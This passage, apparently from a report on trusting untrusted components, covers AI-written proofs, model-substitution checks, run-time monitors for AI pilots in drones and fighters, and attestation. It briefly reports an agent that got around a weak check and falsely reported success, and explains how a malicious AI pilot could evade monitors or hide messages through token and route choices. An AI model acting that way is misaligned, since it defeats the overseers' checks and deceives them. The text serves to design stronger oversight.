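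Checking the output also suits cryptographic code. Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero (2026), in *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, used tools that convert production code into Lean, where AI systems prove it correct and Lean's kernel checks each proof. The conversion tools stay in the trusted computing base because, if they mistranslated the code, the proof would apply to a different program.

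The best evidence about how much such proofs are worth comes from an attack. Early in 2026 AI agents rewrote zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean and proved it correct. de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, stresses that nobody expected this to be possible yet. One of the main theorems is that, for any data under a gigabyte, decompressing the compressed data returns the original. Then a researcher set another AI agent on the code without telling it about the proofs. As kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports, the agent ran the program on more than 105 million test inputs and found:

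- no memory errors in the proved code;
- a memory error in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program needs;
- a crash in the part that reads archive files, about which nobody had proved anything.

A crafted 156-byte file was enough to trigger either fault. The proof was correct, but the faults were in what it assumed or left out. The theorem about decompression also does not show that the compressed output is smaller than the input, because a program that stored the data unchanged would satisfy it.

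*The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) reports errors in AI-written security software that had passed every proof. An encoder for post-quantum cryptography was correct for only one set of parameters, and a routine for deriving keys had parts in the wrong order. In both cases, nobody had specified the property that failed. An agent also got around a weak check and reported success. If the producer can alter the check, the result depends on trusting the producer, so the check has to run on a machine that the producer cannot change.

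Metz notes in *Cyber Defence* that somebody has to write down what the software should do before an AI can prove that it does it, and designers cannot anticipate everything. The drone's builder could accept AI-written radio software if it came with a proof that it never makes a memory error, which would rule out one common way of breaking into the drone. But that proof would not rule out Thompson's login program, which accepts a secret password and need not contain any memory error. To exclude it, the specification has to state that only the right user's password opens the account.

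### A slow chip that checks a fast one

*Verifiable ASICs* (Wahby, Howald and colleagues, 2016) describes a similar arrangement that allows a builder to use an advanced chip without trusting the foundry that made it. An ASIC is a chip designed for one task. The builder orders a fast chip from an untrusted advanced foundry and a slow one from a trusted foundry with old equipment. The fast chip does the calculation and produces evidence that the result is right, and the slow chip checks the evidence.

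Their system, Zebra, treats a calculation as layers of additions and multiplications. The fast chip reports the output. The slow chip then sends random numbers as challenges, and the replies reduce a claim about the output to a claim about the layer below. The chips repeat this until they reach a claim about the input, which the slow chip can check itself because it has the input. If the fast chip makes an error anywhere, its replies will almost certainly be inconsistent, whatever trojan caused the error.

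The builder has to power both chips, so the arrangement saves energy only if

fast chip's work and proof + slow chip's checks + communication < slow chip doing everything itself.

Suppose a task takes 100 joules on the slow, trusted chip and 1 joule on the fast, untrusted one. If the fast chip uses another 50 joules to prove its result and the slow chip uses 20 to check the proof, the total is 71 joules, a saving of 29%. If proving takes 90 joules, the total is 111, more than the slow chip would use alone. The scheme therefore works best for large, regular calculations and when the untrusted foundry's process is much more advanced than the trusted one's. Wahby and colleagues assumed a trusted 350 nm process and an untrusted 7 nm one.

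Under those conditions Zebra matched or beat the slow chip working alone on some real tasks, including calculations used in cryptography. The researchers used detailed designs and simulation and did not have the chips made. They also did not count some preparatory work. A 2017 follow-up, *Full Accounting for Verifiable Outsourcing*, counted that work and still found cases in which the method is worthwhile. The drone's flight controller is unlikely to be one of them, because its calculations are small enough for an old chip from a trusted foundry to do directly.

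### Checking which model answered

Many customers use AI models on a provider's computers and see only the text that comes back. The provider could save money by running a smaller model, or someone could swap in a tampered copy. According to *FlashProve-Next* (2026), customers cannot detect occasional substitution from the visible text alone. One remedy, attestation, relies on evidence from the provider's hardware, while the alternatives test the answers themselves.

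If the model's weights are public, a customer can rerun a sample of the answers on a trusted machine. As with sampling chips from a shipment, if the provider cheats on 5% of its answers, 60 random checks have a 95% chance of including a false one. This deters a provider that wants to cut costs, since small savings on a few answers are hardly worth the risk of being caught. It does little against a saboteur who changes one answer in a million, unless the customer reruns every answer that matters.

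Rerunning a model on the same input may not reproduce its answer exactly, because computers round the results of sums. On a machine that keeps three digits, adding 0.004 to 1.00 gives 1.00, and adding 0.004 again still gives 1.00. If the machine adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and the total rounds to 1.01. The processors that run AI models add numbers in an order that depends on the hardware and on how many requests they handle at once. Two machines that both run the model correctly can therefore calculate slightly different scores for the next token, and pick different tokens when two candidates are almost tied.

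Checkers deal with this by measuring how far an answer strays from the expected one and raising an alarm above a threshold. In *DiFR* (2025), the service always chooses the most likely token, and the checker replays the answer on a trusted copy of the model. Within 300 tokens, this method detected almost perfectly when a model's weights had been cut to four bits each. The provider does no extra work, but the customer needs the weights and a machine that can run them.

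*From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of security for AI services, covers two other methods. In TOPLOC, the provider sends short fingerprints of the model's internal values. These fingerprints tolerate rounding differences and take up 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, according to the method's 2025 paper. Model equality testing needs no help from the provider, because the customer compares a batch of the service's answers with answers from a reference copy of the model. With about ten samples per prompt, it detected various alterations with a median success rate of 77%.

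Companies that keep their weights secret need a different method. A zero-knowledge proof lets a customer check that a calculation is correct without seeing the weights. These proofs are slow to produce. The survey cites a system called zkLLM that takes up to 15 minutes per proof for models of up to 13 billion weights, which normally answer in seconds.

*Seal, Then Sample* (2026) extends cryptographic proofs to a model with 70 billion weights by proving only a random sample of the calculation's pieces. Like many such systems, it proves statements about a simplified version of the model that avoids rounding differences. The proof shows that the answer agrees with this simplified version, but not that the provider's machines ran the ordinary model earlier. That may be enough for a customer who cares only about the answer, but an inspector who wants to know what a data centre computed would need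 more.

*FlashProve-Next*, from November 2026, aims to close this gap. Its proofs cover the calculation the provider actually ran, with ordinary rounding, and a customer can check them on an ordinary processor without seeing the weights. They show that the share of the calculation outside a rounding tolerance and the share of tokens that break the agreed rule for choosing them are both below public limits. A provider cannot save money by faking a suitable record afterwards, because that would cost at least as much as running the model honestly.

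If the limit on rule-breaking tokens were 1%, a saboteur could falsify ten tokens in a 1,000-token answer without exceeding it, and one missing "not" can reverse a report's meaning. The tolerance for rounding also allows a covert channel, because a provider can encode a message in its choices between nearly tied tokens. Tighter limits reduce both risks but raise more false alarms about machines that are working correctly.

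### Tasks that a checker cannot cover

No such check exists for the drone's vision model. A cryptographic proof could show that a particular model examined a particular picture and reported no vehicles. If a painted mark triggered a backdoor in the model, the proof would be valid even though the report was false. A small trusted program that could tell whether a vehicle was there would make the model unnecessary. The builder can check only limited properties of the answer, such as whether a reported truck has a plausible size for the drone's altitude, and that does not help with a vehicle the model leaves out.

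A correct answer can also carry a secret. A producer asked to factor 2,773 can send one bit by choosing whether to list 47 or 59 first. An agent choosing among 1,024 acceptable routes can send ten bits, and a proof of 17 million lines can hide far more. Designers can close part of this channel by requiring a single standard form, such as the smaller factor first, and by discarding the proof once the checker has accepted it. The producer can still send information through the timing of its answers unless the checker releases results on a fixed schedule. Giving the producer no secrets is safer, which is easy when it is proving a theorem but impossible when it has to examine the drone's pictures.

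## Limiting an untrusted controller in aircraft and weapons

Most of a pilot's decisions have no test of correctness that a checker could apply. No short program can tell whether turning left is the best move in a dogfight, but a program can often calculate whether the aircraft could still avoid disaster after the turn. A run-time monitor is a trusted component that makes this calculation while an untrusted controller flies, and takes over when a limit is near. Monitors suit AI pilots because nobody can prove that an AI pilot is correct. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* that neural networks can misbehave on unusual inputs, in conditions unlike their training, and under deliberate attack.

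### A simple backup for a complex pilot

The best-known design of this kind is Simplex, which the computer scientist Lui Sha set out in 2001. It has three parts:

- A complex controller normally flies the aircraft. It performs best, but nobody can fully verify it.
- A simple controller stands ready. It performs less well, but engineers can verify it.
- A trusted monitor applies a switching rule. Before each command takes effect, the monitor works out what state the aircraft would be in afterwards. If the simple controller could still recover from there, the command goes through. If not, the simple controller takes over.

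Sha explains the principle with a sorting task in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*. The system has a slow sorting program that is short enough to prove correct and a fast one that is not. The fast program can rearrange the items in a list but cannot add, change or delete any. A trusted component then checks that the list is in order. If it isn't, or if the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list, so the output is correct whatever the fast program does.

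A flight controller's output can't be checked for correctness the way a sorted list can, so Simplex checks only whether the aircraft could still recover. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, which has two sets of control software in addition to its triplicated hardware. The normal software is complex and was new with that aircraft. The secondary software is based on the Boeing 747's, which had been in service for more than 25 years. While the normal software is in control, the aircraft should stay within the conditions that the secondary software can handle.

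Simplex works only if the complex controller cannot interfere with the monitor or the simple controller. An AI pilot that could overwrite the monitor's memory, or use up the processor time the monitor needs, could escape its limits. The monitor therefore needs its own chip or a well-isolated compartment.

### Fifty metres from the boundary

The drone's flight controller has to keep the aircraft inside its assigned area whatever the AI pilot commands. Suppose the drone is flying straight at the boundary at 20 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared. It needs

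20² ÷ (2 × 5) = 40 metres

to stop. The sensors, the processor and the motors together take half a second to respond, and the drone covers another 10 metres in that time. The monitor must therefore take over when the boundary is 50 metres away. The distance rises steeply with speed, from 15 metres at 10 metres per second to 105 metres at 30, so the monitor has to recalculate it continually.

The 50-metre figure assumes that the drone holds its speed during the half-second delay, but a malicious controller could accelerate. At 5 metres per second squared, the drone would reach 22.5 metres per second before the brakes took effect and travel about 61 metres in all before stopping. A design that has to withstand every possible controller behaviour must use the larger figure.

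Measurement errors eat into the margin too:

| Error | Distance the drone really needs | Result if the monitor acts at a measured 50 metres |
|---|---|---|
| The boundary is 5 metres closer than measured | 50 metres | Crosses by 5 metres |
| The drone is flying at 22 metres per second, not 20 | 59.4 metres | Crosses by 9.4 metres |
| A tailwind cuts the braking to 4 metres per second squared | 60 metres | Crosses by 10 metres |

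The monitor would have to act at 76.5 metres to withstand all three errors at once, even without allowing for hostile acceleration. Each metre added to this threshold keeps the AI pilot out of airspace it might need.

The backup must also bring the aircraft to a state where it can stay safely. A small drone with rotors can stop and hover, but a fixed-wing aircraft has to keep moving, so its backup might fly a circle that is known to be clear. The designer must also decide when the monitor should return control to the AI pilot. If it does so as soon as the drone is out of danger, a faulty AI pilot may head straight for the boundary again. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes "latched" designs, which keep the backup in control until a separate condition is met, such as a person's approval.

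### Limiting commands gradually

Simplex brakes hard or not at all. A control barrier function instead narrows the range of permitted commands as the danger gets closer. Let x be the state of the aircraft, here its distance d from the boundary and its speed v towards it. Let u be the command, here the acceleration towards the boundary. Let h(x) be the safety margin, which is positive when the aircraft is safe and zero when it has only just enough room to stop. The filter permits a command only if

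ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α h(x).

Here ḣ(x, u) is the rate at which the margin changes if the aircraft in state x follows command u, and α is a positive number that the designer chooses. The margin can shrink at a rate of at most α times its current value. After t seconds it is at least e^(−αt) times its starting value, so it never falls below zero.

If the response delay is ignored, the drone's margin is its distance from the boundary minus its braking distance:

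h = d − v²/10.

With α set to 1 per second, the condition becomes

u ≤ 5h/v − 5.

At 20 metres per second, this gives the following limits:

| Distance from boundary | Margin h | Permitted command |
|---|---|---|
| 80 metres | 40 metres | Accelerate by up to 5 metres per second squared |
| 60 metres | 20 metres | Hold speed or brake |
| 50 metres | 10 metres | Brake at 2.5 or more |
| 40 metres | 0 | Brake at the full 5 |

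The filter passes on any command within the limit and replaces any other with the nearest permitted one.

Engineers disagree about whether Simplex systems or barrier filters are better. Hobbs and colleagues say that barrier filters avoid chatter, the rapid switching back and forth that can wear out a Simplex system's motors. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* (2026) says that barrier filters also chatter and have to solve an optimisation problem in flight, and it favours Simplex for small computers. The drone's single limit needs only one comparison, so the extra computation for optimisation matters mainly for aircraft that must respect many limits at once.

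Finding a suitable h is the harder problem. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the usual methods do not scale well to complex aircraft, and the safe region they produce may be much smaller than the true one. A designer can avoid needing a formula for h by having the aircraft continually simulate its backup manoeuvre and intervene when the manoeuvre would only just succeed.

Researchers have tested both approaches in simulation. In *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022) derived a switching rule for a small power network from a barrier function. The power network stayed safe even when they attacked its neural controller. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) showed that checks during operation can replace a proof that the backup controller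 is safe, so the backup can also be untrusted if the checks are sound. In their simulations, neural networks flew groups of F-16s without collisions, although the networks sometimes issued unsafe commands.

### Pulling up from the ground

The strongest operational evidence comes from the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which guards against human error. In May 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness in an F-16 over Arizona while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds while the instructor shouted over the radio for the student to recover. Auto GCAS then rolled the jet level and pulled it up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

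Auto GCAS works like Simplex with a simulated backup. It predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled level and pulled up at 5g, and compares that path with a digital map of the terrain. If the path comes too close to the ground, the system starts the manoeuvre. Using one fixed manoeuvre makes it easier to verify and lets pilots know what to expect.

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, and reports that the system can prevent 98% of crashes in which a working aircraft flies into the ground. Such crashes cause 75% of F-16 pilot deaths and 26% of aircraft losses, according to Weber's *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (2024).

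The laboratory's tally of saves does not include a count of unwanted activations, although its engineers took these very seriously. One pilot told researchers that a single false "fly-up", an automatic climb when no collision was coming, would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. Hobbs and colleagues list the system's requirements in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions.

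A 1995 study defined interference by having pilots dive at the ground at various angles and speeds and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. From the results, the engineers decided that a recovery is justified if it starts less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. Pilots can choose a mode with smaller safety buffers for low-level flying, or switch the system off.

These features suit a pilot who wants to survive but would be dangerous with a hostile controller. Auto GCAS must not activate during landing, during aerial refuelling, at very low speed, when the nose is pitched too steeply into the airflow, or when a subsystem it relies on has failed. A malicious AI pilot could deliberately put the aircraft into one of these conditions and then crash it. The record shows that a monitor can rescue an aircraft from an honest mistake, but it provides little evidence about sabotage.

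### An AI pilot in a fighter

The US military has also let AI fly a real fighter, the X-62A, a modified F-16 built to fly with experimental control software. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) describes the first AI flights, in December 2022 under the Air Combat Evolution programme. In September 2023 the AI flew the X-62A against a crewed F-16 in close-range dogfights.

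If the X-62A exceeds preset limits, its safety system disconnects the experimental software and returns control to a safety pilot using the ordinary F-16 controls. Safety pilots on board during the dogfights could also switch the AI off at any time, but did not need to. The team began with defensive manoeuvres before allowing attacks in which the two aircraft flew nose to nose.

According to DefenseScoop (2024), the programme made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, and the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over that period. The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air* reports that the team reprogrammed the AI almost daily.

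Such rapid change is a good reason to use monitors. Engineers could not have verified each new version of the AI from scratch, but a proof that a separate monitor is correct stays valid when only the untrusted software it limits changes. The term "flight-critical" suggests that some of the changed lines may have been in software that the aircraft's safety depended on, and those lines would have needed new checks.

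Twenty-one flights are too few to show how reliable an AI pilot is. Even if none of them had a dangerous failure, the true failure rate could be as high as 13% of flights, at 95% confidence. In commercial aviation, the worst failures must be rarer than one in a billion flight hours. The X-62A's safety therefore rested mainly on its limits and on human pilots who could take the controls, and an uncrewed aircraft has no pilot on board.

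### Interchangeable AI pilots

The US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) are uncrewed jets that will fly alongside crewed fighters. The Air Force wants about 500 of them by 2032 and 1,000 in all. General Atomics makes the FQ-42 and Anduril makes the FQ-44. The Air Force buys the AI pilots separately.

The Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA), a government-owned standard, divides the software into flight autonomy and mission autonomy. Flight autonomy keeps the aircraft flying safely and belongs to the airframe. Mission autonomy is the AI pilot, which interprets a human's orders and tells the flight software what to do. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CCA's AI Pilots Step into the Spotlight* says suppliers can update an AI pilot without worrying about the aircraft's safety, because the flight software and the interface stay the same.

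By late 2026, flights had shown that the interface works with several suppliers:

- In February, software from Collins Aerospace controlled General Atomics' jet for more than four hours while a person on the ground gave the orders, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Working with Collins, Shield AI to Build Autonomy Software*. Separate flight software handled take-off and landing on the company's aircraft.
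- On 24 February, Anduril's jet flew with software from the company Shield AI and then switched to Anduril's own without landing. Anduril said that both programs carried out the same test manoeuvres.
- In October, the pilot of an F-22 fighter gave broad orders to an uncrewed Anduril jet, which worked out how to carry them out, as ExecutiveGov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test* reports.
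- Shield AI says its software has also flown several of the jets in formation and coordinated their simulated air-combat tactics, according to Defense Daily's *Hivemind Enabled Drone Teaming for USAF CCA Last Month, Shield AI Says*.

In June 2026 the Air Force contracted six companies for AI pilots and required all of them to follow A-GRA. It is paying three of them, Anduril, Collins and Shield AI, to compete, and plans to choose a main supplier by summer 2027. Open Arsenal's *Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA)* estimates that swapping AI pilots takes hours instead of months, while a Shield AI executive told Air & Space Forces Magazine that fitting its software to a new aircraft takes weeks.

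These flights are evidence of compatibility, but they do not show that the flight software would limit a malicious AI pilot, because the suppliers were cooperating. In DARPA's HACMS trials, by contrast, attackers controlled a component and tried to misuse it. The Air Force presents A-GRA mainly as a way to avoid dependence on one supplier. A shared interface is a good place for a monitor, but whether it limits an AI pilot depends on which commands the flight software refuses.

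The trusted side can also fail. On 6 April 2026 a General Atomics prototype crashed shortly after take-off and was a total loss, though nobody was hurt. The company traced the crash to the autopilot, which had miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity (*YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing*, 2026). It resumed flights in May after safety reviews and software changes. Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* describes the autopilot as a new, high-performance design developed for the prototype. Separating the AI pilot from the autopilot does not protect the aircraft from a fault in the autopilot itself. Under Simplex, the trusted component should be simple and proven, as the 747's control software was for the 777.

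### Deceiving the monitor

A monitor can calculate correctly and still act on false information. Auto GCAS relies on GPS and a digital terrain map, and an error in either can make a mountain appear in the wrong place. Hobbs and colleagues recommend checking that each component is still sending signals and that its readings are plausible. These checks catch a failed sensor or a sudden jump. But an attacker who sends false GPS signals can avoid a jump by shifting the drone's apparent position by one metre per second. After five minutes the error is 300 metres, six times the margin in the 50-metre rule.

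The monitor's sensors belong to the trusted computing base, so it should not rely on the foreign camera to measure distance. It can check GPS against sensors that work differently, such as accelerometers, but its designers must still decide how it responds when they disagree. Auto GCAS does not act when a supporting subsystem has failed, so an attacker who can cause such a failure also removes the protection. The drone's monitor could instead stop the aircraft whenever it loses its position, but then anyone who can jam GPS can stop the drone.

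An attacker can exploit an override. Even when the AI pilot is working correctly, false signals that place the drone at the edge of its permitted area would make the monitor halt it in mid-air, where it is easy to shoot down. An unnecessary climb could expose a low-flying fighter to enemy radar. Wider margins make the aircraft less likely to cross a limit but give an attacker more opportunities to trigger the override. The off switch that won pilots' trust in Auto GCAS is also a risk if the untrusted software can operate it.

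A monitor also enforces only the limits that somebody wrote down, so an AI pilot that stays inside its permitted area can still photograph the wrong road, waste the battery or signal its position through its flight path.

### Rules for using force

Engineers have a good case for applying these designs to armed aircraft. A monitor can restrict a weapon to a set place and time even if its AI pilot is untrusted, and the guarantee holds through every update to the pilot's software. Hobbs and colleagues see such monitors as a near-term route to certifying autonomous controllers, but warn that a monitor does not remove the need for some confidence in the controller.

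The method depends on turning a rule into a formula. "Do not hit the ground" becomes

aircraft altitude − terrain height ≥ 0,

and the aircraft can measure or look up both quantities. "Do not strike civilians" has no such form. Under the laws of war, civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in hostilities, so the answer can depend on what a person is doing and why. An attack on a lawful target is also forbidden if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. No sensor measures intent or military advantage.

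A designer could use an AI model to identify civilians and write the rule in terms of its output. The rule would then be easy to enforce, but the model would become part of the trusted computing base. If a painted mark or an unusual coat caused the model to misclassify someone, the monitor would enforce the rule using the wrong classification.

Human Rights Watch argued in 2012 that fully autonomous weapons could not comply with the laws of war and would make it hard to hold anyone responsible for unlawful deaths. In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and on those whose effects users cannot adequately predict. For other autonomous weapons, it recommended limits on the types of target and on the area, duration and scale of use.

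Monitors could enforce several of the Red Cross's limits. For example, one could ensure that a drone releases its weapon only within a given square kilometre, during the next 20 minutes and after an operator's approval. The monitor could not detect whether a family had driven into the square since the operator drew it. Certification that the drone stays in its area is therefore no evidence that its strikes are lawful, and commanders who treat it as evidence may use the weapon more freely than they should.

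The Air Force says that only a human can authorise a weapon's release. On 15 July 2026 an Anduril prototype launched a live air-to-air missile at a digital target over the Mojave Desert. Anduril's software received the target data, and a human operator then authorised the shot, according to Primary Ignition's *Air Force CCA Program Gets Names, Targets 500 Aircraft by 2032* (2026).

Requiring an operator to approve strikes stops the AI pilot from firing on its own, if it cannot bypass or forge the approval. This is a weaker safeguard against a wrong target, because an operator who sees only what the AI pilot reports may approve a strike on a bus that it has labelled a missile launcher. The approval is a more independent check if the operator also has pictures or radar data that did not pass through the AI pilot, and enough time to study them.

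## What a supplier can still change after delivery

A proof or an inspection applies only to the version of a part that engineers examined. Many suppliers can later replace that version by sending an update, so the drone's camera might arrive without malicious code in March and be running different software in April. Suppliers may also be able to reach the product through a remote maintenance link, and some can disable it by withdrawing a service it needs.

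### The access a supplier keeps

| Product | What the supplier can do after delivery | What the owner can do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed chip that accepts no updates | Nothing, unless a hidden trigger reaches it from outside | Control the chip's inputs |
| Software or AI model on the owner's machines, with no link to the supplier | Offer a new version | Test the new version or keep the old one |
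| Product that needs regular data, parts or licences | Stop providing them | Hold stocks, find a second source |
| Device with a remote link to the supplier | Change it or stop it at any time | Cut, filter or delay the link |
| AI model on the supplier's computers | Replace it, alter its answers, record what customers send, withdraw it | Check the answers, keep an alternative ready |

Suppliers have used remote access to equipment after delivery. In 2022 Russian soldiers took farm machinery worth almost $5 million from a John Deere dealer in the occupied Ukrainian city of Melitopol. When it reached Chechnya, nobody could start it because someone had locked it remotely. Outsiders can also take over a supplier's remote access. On the morning of Russia's full-scale invasion, attackers got into the management network of the satellite company Viasat and sent commands that disabled tens of thousands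 of modems across Europe. The modems accepted the commands because they came from the network that normally sends maintenance commands.

A government can also compel a supplier to restrict access. According to JBizNews' *The Skeptic Anthropic Hired to Break Its AI Now Helps Calm Washington*, on 12 June 2026 the Trump administration barred foreigners from two new hosted Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and the company complied by cutting off every customer. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model in this way from a user who has already downloaded it.

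Owners need updates to repair accidental flaws, so they cannot solve the problem by refusing them all. They can delay each update, try it on a few units first and keep the old version in case the new one goes wrong. The trial would still miss a backdoor that stays inactive until the trial is over.

### How a machine proves what it runs

An owner who controls updates still needs to know which version a remote machine is running. The machine's own software is not a reliable source for this, because malicious software can report the expected version. Attestation is cryptographic evidence of what software or model a machine is running, and it usually depends on hardware that the machine's software cannot alter. In many computers this is a security chip called a trusted platform module.

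Measured boot gathers the evidence while the machine starts. The security chip contains a register, a small store for one number, and software can change that number in only one way:

new value = hash(old value, next program).

A hash is a short fingerprint of some data. Anyone can calculate it, but nobody can feasibly find different data with the same fingerprint. The drone's main computer would start as follows:

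1. When the power comes on, the register is at zero. A first program runs from memory that nobody can rewrite.
2. The first program reads the second one, the boot loader, and has the security chip update the register with it. Only then does it start the boot loader.
3. The boot loader does the same with the operating system, which does the same with the flight software.
4. The ground station sends the drone a random number that it has never used before.
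5. The security chip signs the register's value together with the random number. Its signing key never leaves the chip, and a certificate from the chip's maker vouches for the key.
6. The ground station checks the certificate, the signature and the random number, which rules out an old report. It then compares the value with the one that the approved software should produce.

A toy example shows how changing one program affects the register's final value. Suppose each program is a three-digit number, and the "hash" is the last three digits of 7 × old register value + next program. If the boot loader is 412, the operating system 385 and the flight software 906, the register goes from 0 to 412, then to 269 and then to 789. If someone changes the operating system to 386, the register ends at 796, although the flight software is the same.

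In the toy version, an attacker could hide the change by altering the flight software to 899, which brings the register back to 789. With a real hash, an attacker could not feasibly find such an alteration. Malicious software also cannot erase the record of itself, because the previous program made that record before the malicious software ran, and the register accepts only additions.

The ground station could withhold the radio key for a mission until the drone sends a valid report. If a supplier had changed any measured program, the value in the report would not match the expected one and the drone would not get its key. The camera has its own processor and software, so this check would catch a change there only if the camera also produces a report.

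A matching value shows that the machine loaded the expected files, but those files may be compromised. SolarWinds' customers would have seen a match, since the compromised update was the official release. Measured boot records programs only as they load, so it misses an attacker who later exploits a flaw in a running program.

### Protected execution on processors and AI chips

Attestation of a whole machine does little for a customer who rents part of someone else's server, because the administrator can read the server's memory. Protected execution addresses this by having the processor encrypt the memory of one program or virtual machine with a key that stays inside the processor, so the operating system and the administrator see only ciphertext. Intel offers SGX for single programs and TDX for virtual machines, and AMD offers SEV-SNP for virtual machines.

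When a protected virtual machine starts, the processor hashes its initial contents and signs the result with a key that the processor's maker has certified. The customer checks this signed report before sending any secrets. Nvidia has extended this method to its AI chips, starting with the H100. The AI chip signs a report on its firmware and settings, and data passing between it and the processor is encrypted. If the protected software also hashes the weights it loads, customers can learn which model they are using. A company could also use this method to run secret weights in a data centre it does not own.

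All of this assumes that nobody can get a key out of the processor or interfere with its memory. In September and October 2025, academic researchers published three physical attacks that break the assumption.

| Attack | Access needed | Cost of equipment | Products affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (KU Leuven, University of Birmingham) | Brief physical access to the server, then control of its software | About $50 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP on servers with DDR4 memory |
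| WireTap (Georgia Tech, Purdue) | Physical access and control of the server's software | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX on servers with DDR4 memory |
| TEE.fail (Georgia Tech, Purdue, the company Synkhronix) | Physical access and control of the server's software | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP on servers with newer DDR5 memory, and through them Nvidia's protected AI computing |

Battering RAM exposed protected data on Intel machines and let altered software pass as genuine on AMD ones. The other two attacks did wider damage because they extracted signing keys. Whoever holds such a key can sign a false report about software running on a different, unprotected machine, and the report will look genuine to a remote customer. TEE.fail used this to pass off unprotected AI computing as protected.

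Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to withstand physical attacks of this kind, and AMD said it planned no fix for TEE.fail. Intel advised customers to keep servers in physically secure places, and Nvidia also pointed to physical controls to reduce the risk. These replies are reasonable for a customer who trusts the data centre's owner and fears hackers or one dishonest administrator. They don't help a customer who distrusts the owner, and that distrust is a main reason to buy protected execution.

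Attestation therefore moves trust to other parties without removing the need for it. Someone who relies on a report still has to trust:

- the company that designed the chip and certifies its keys, along with the foundry that made it;
- everyone who has had physical access to the machine, and, because of key theft, to any other machine whose key the verifier would accept;
- the authors of the measured software, and whoever supplies the list of expected values;
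- the signature method.

Intel's reports use the elliptic curve P-256. If Valsorda reads the warnings of December 2026 correctly, attackers may be able to forge the reports without touching a server. A customer with a copy of the weights can rely less on the reports by rerunning a sample of the answers.

### Buses, fighters and AI chips

Suppliers of very different products have been suspected of keeping access after delivery, on evidence of varying strength. Ruter, the public transport operator for Oslo and its surroundings, ran the best test. In 2025 it took a new electric bus from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong and an older bus from the Dutch manufacturer VDL into a mountain chamber that blocks outside signals. Yutong could access its bus over the mobile network to update software and diagnose faults, and this access extended to the control system for the battery and power supply. Ruter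 concluded that Yutong could in theory stop or disable the bus, but not steer it. The bus's cameras had no internet connection. The VDL bus had no equipment for remote updates.

Ruter showed that the capability existed and reported no misuse of it. Yutong said that it obeys local laws, uses the data only for maintenance and improvement, and stores it encrypted in Frankfurt. Remote updates are also common in cars from many countries, so the connection alone does not indicate hostile intent. Ruter announced stricter requirements for future purchases and work on a barrier that would delay signals to the buses, so that its staff could inspect updates before they arrived. The barrier was possible because the remote connection ran through one place, where an engineer could cut it by removing a SIM card.

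European worries about the F-35 grew in March 2025, when the United States paused intelligence sharing with Ukraine. Politicians and commentators asked whether Washington could disable allies' jets with a "kill switch". The Pentagon's F-35 office said no such switch exists, and Belgium's chief of defence said he had no indication of one. Nobody has published evidence that one exists.

The United States could weaken another country's F-35s without a kill switch, which remains a rumour. The programme is set up so that the jets depend on American software updates, spare parts and data files that help them recognise enemy radars. Without these, an F-35 would still take off, but it would become easier to shoot down as enemy equipment changed, and in time it would run out of parts. No one has shown that the United States has cut off any country that flies the F-35. It did expel Turkey from the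 programme in 2019, after Turkey bought a Russian air defence system, and kept the jets Turkey had ordered.

The case with the least evidence is the H20, an AI chip that Nvidia designed for China to stay within American export limits. On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain alleged backdoor risks in the chip. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for location tracking in exported chips and American experts' claims that tracking and remote shutdown were already feasible. It published no evidence that the H20 had either capability. Nvidia denied that its chips have backdoors "that would give anyone a remote way to access or control them", and its security chief argued against ever adding a kill switch, since hackers could use it.

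Neither the maker's denial nor an accusation from a government that was urging its companies to buy Chinese chips proves much. China could have put H20s on an isolated network and watched for attempts to communicate, as Ruter did with the bus. That test might have found a tracking function that sends signals, but it could not have ruled out a hidden trigger, for reasons that apply to every chip.

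### Anthropic's models at the Pentagon

In 2026 a U.S. court considered the same question about an American supplier. The Pentagon had used Claude Gov, a version of Anthropic's Claude for national security work, since March 2025. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the dispute between them. Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for a contract allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two.

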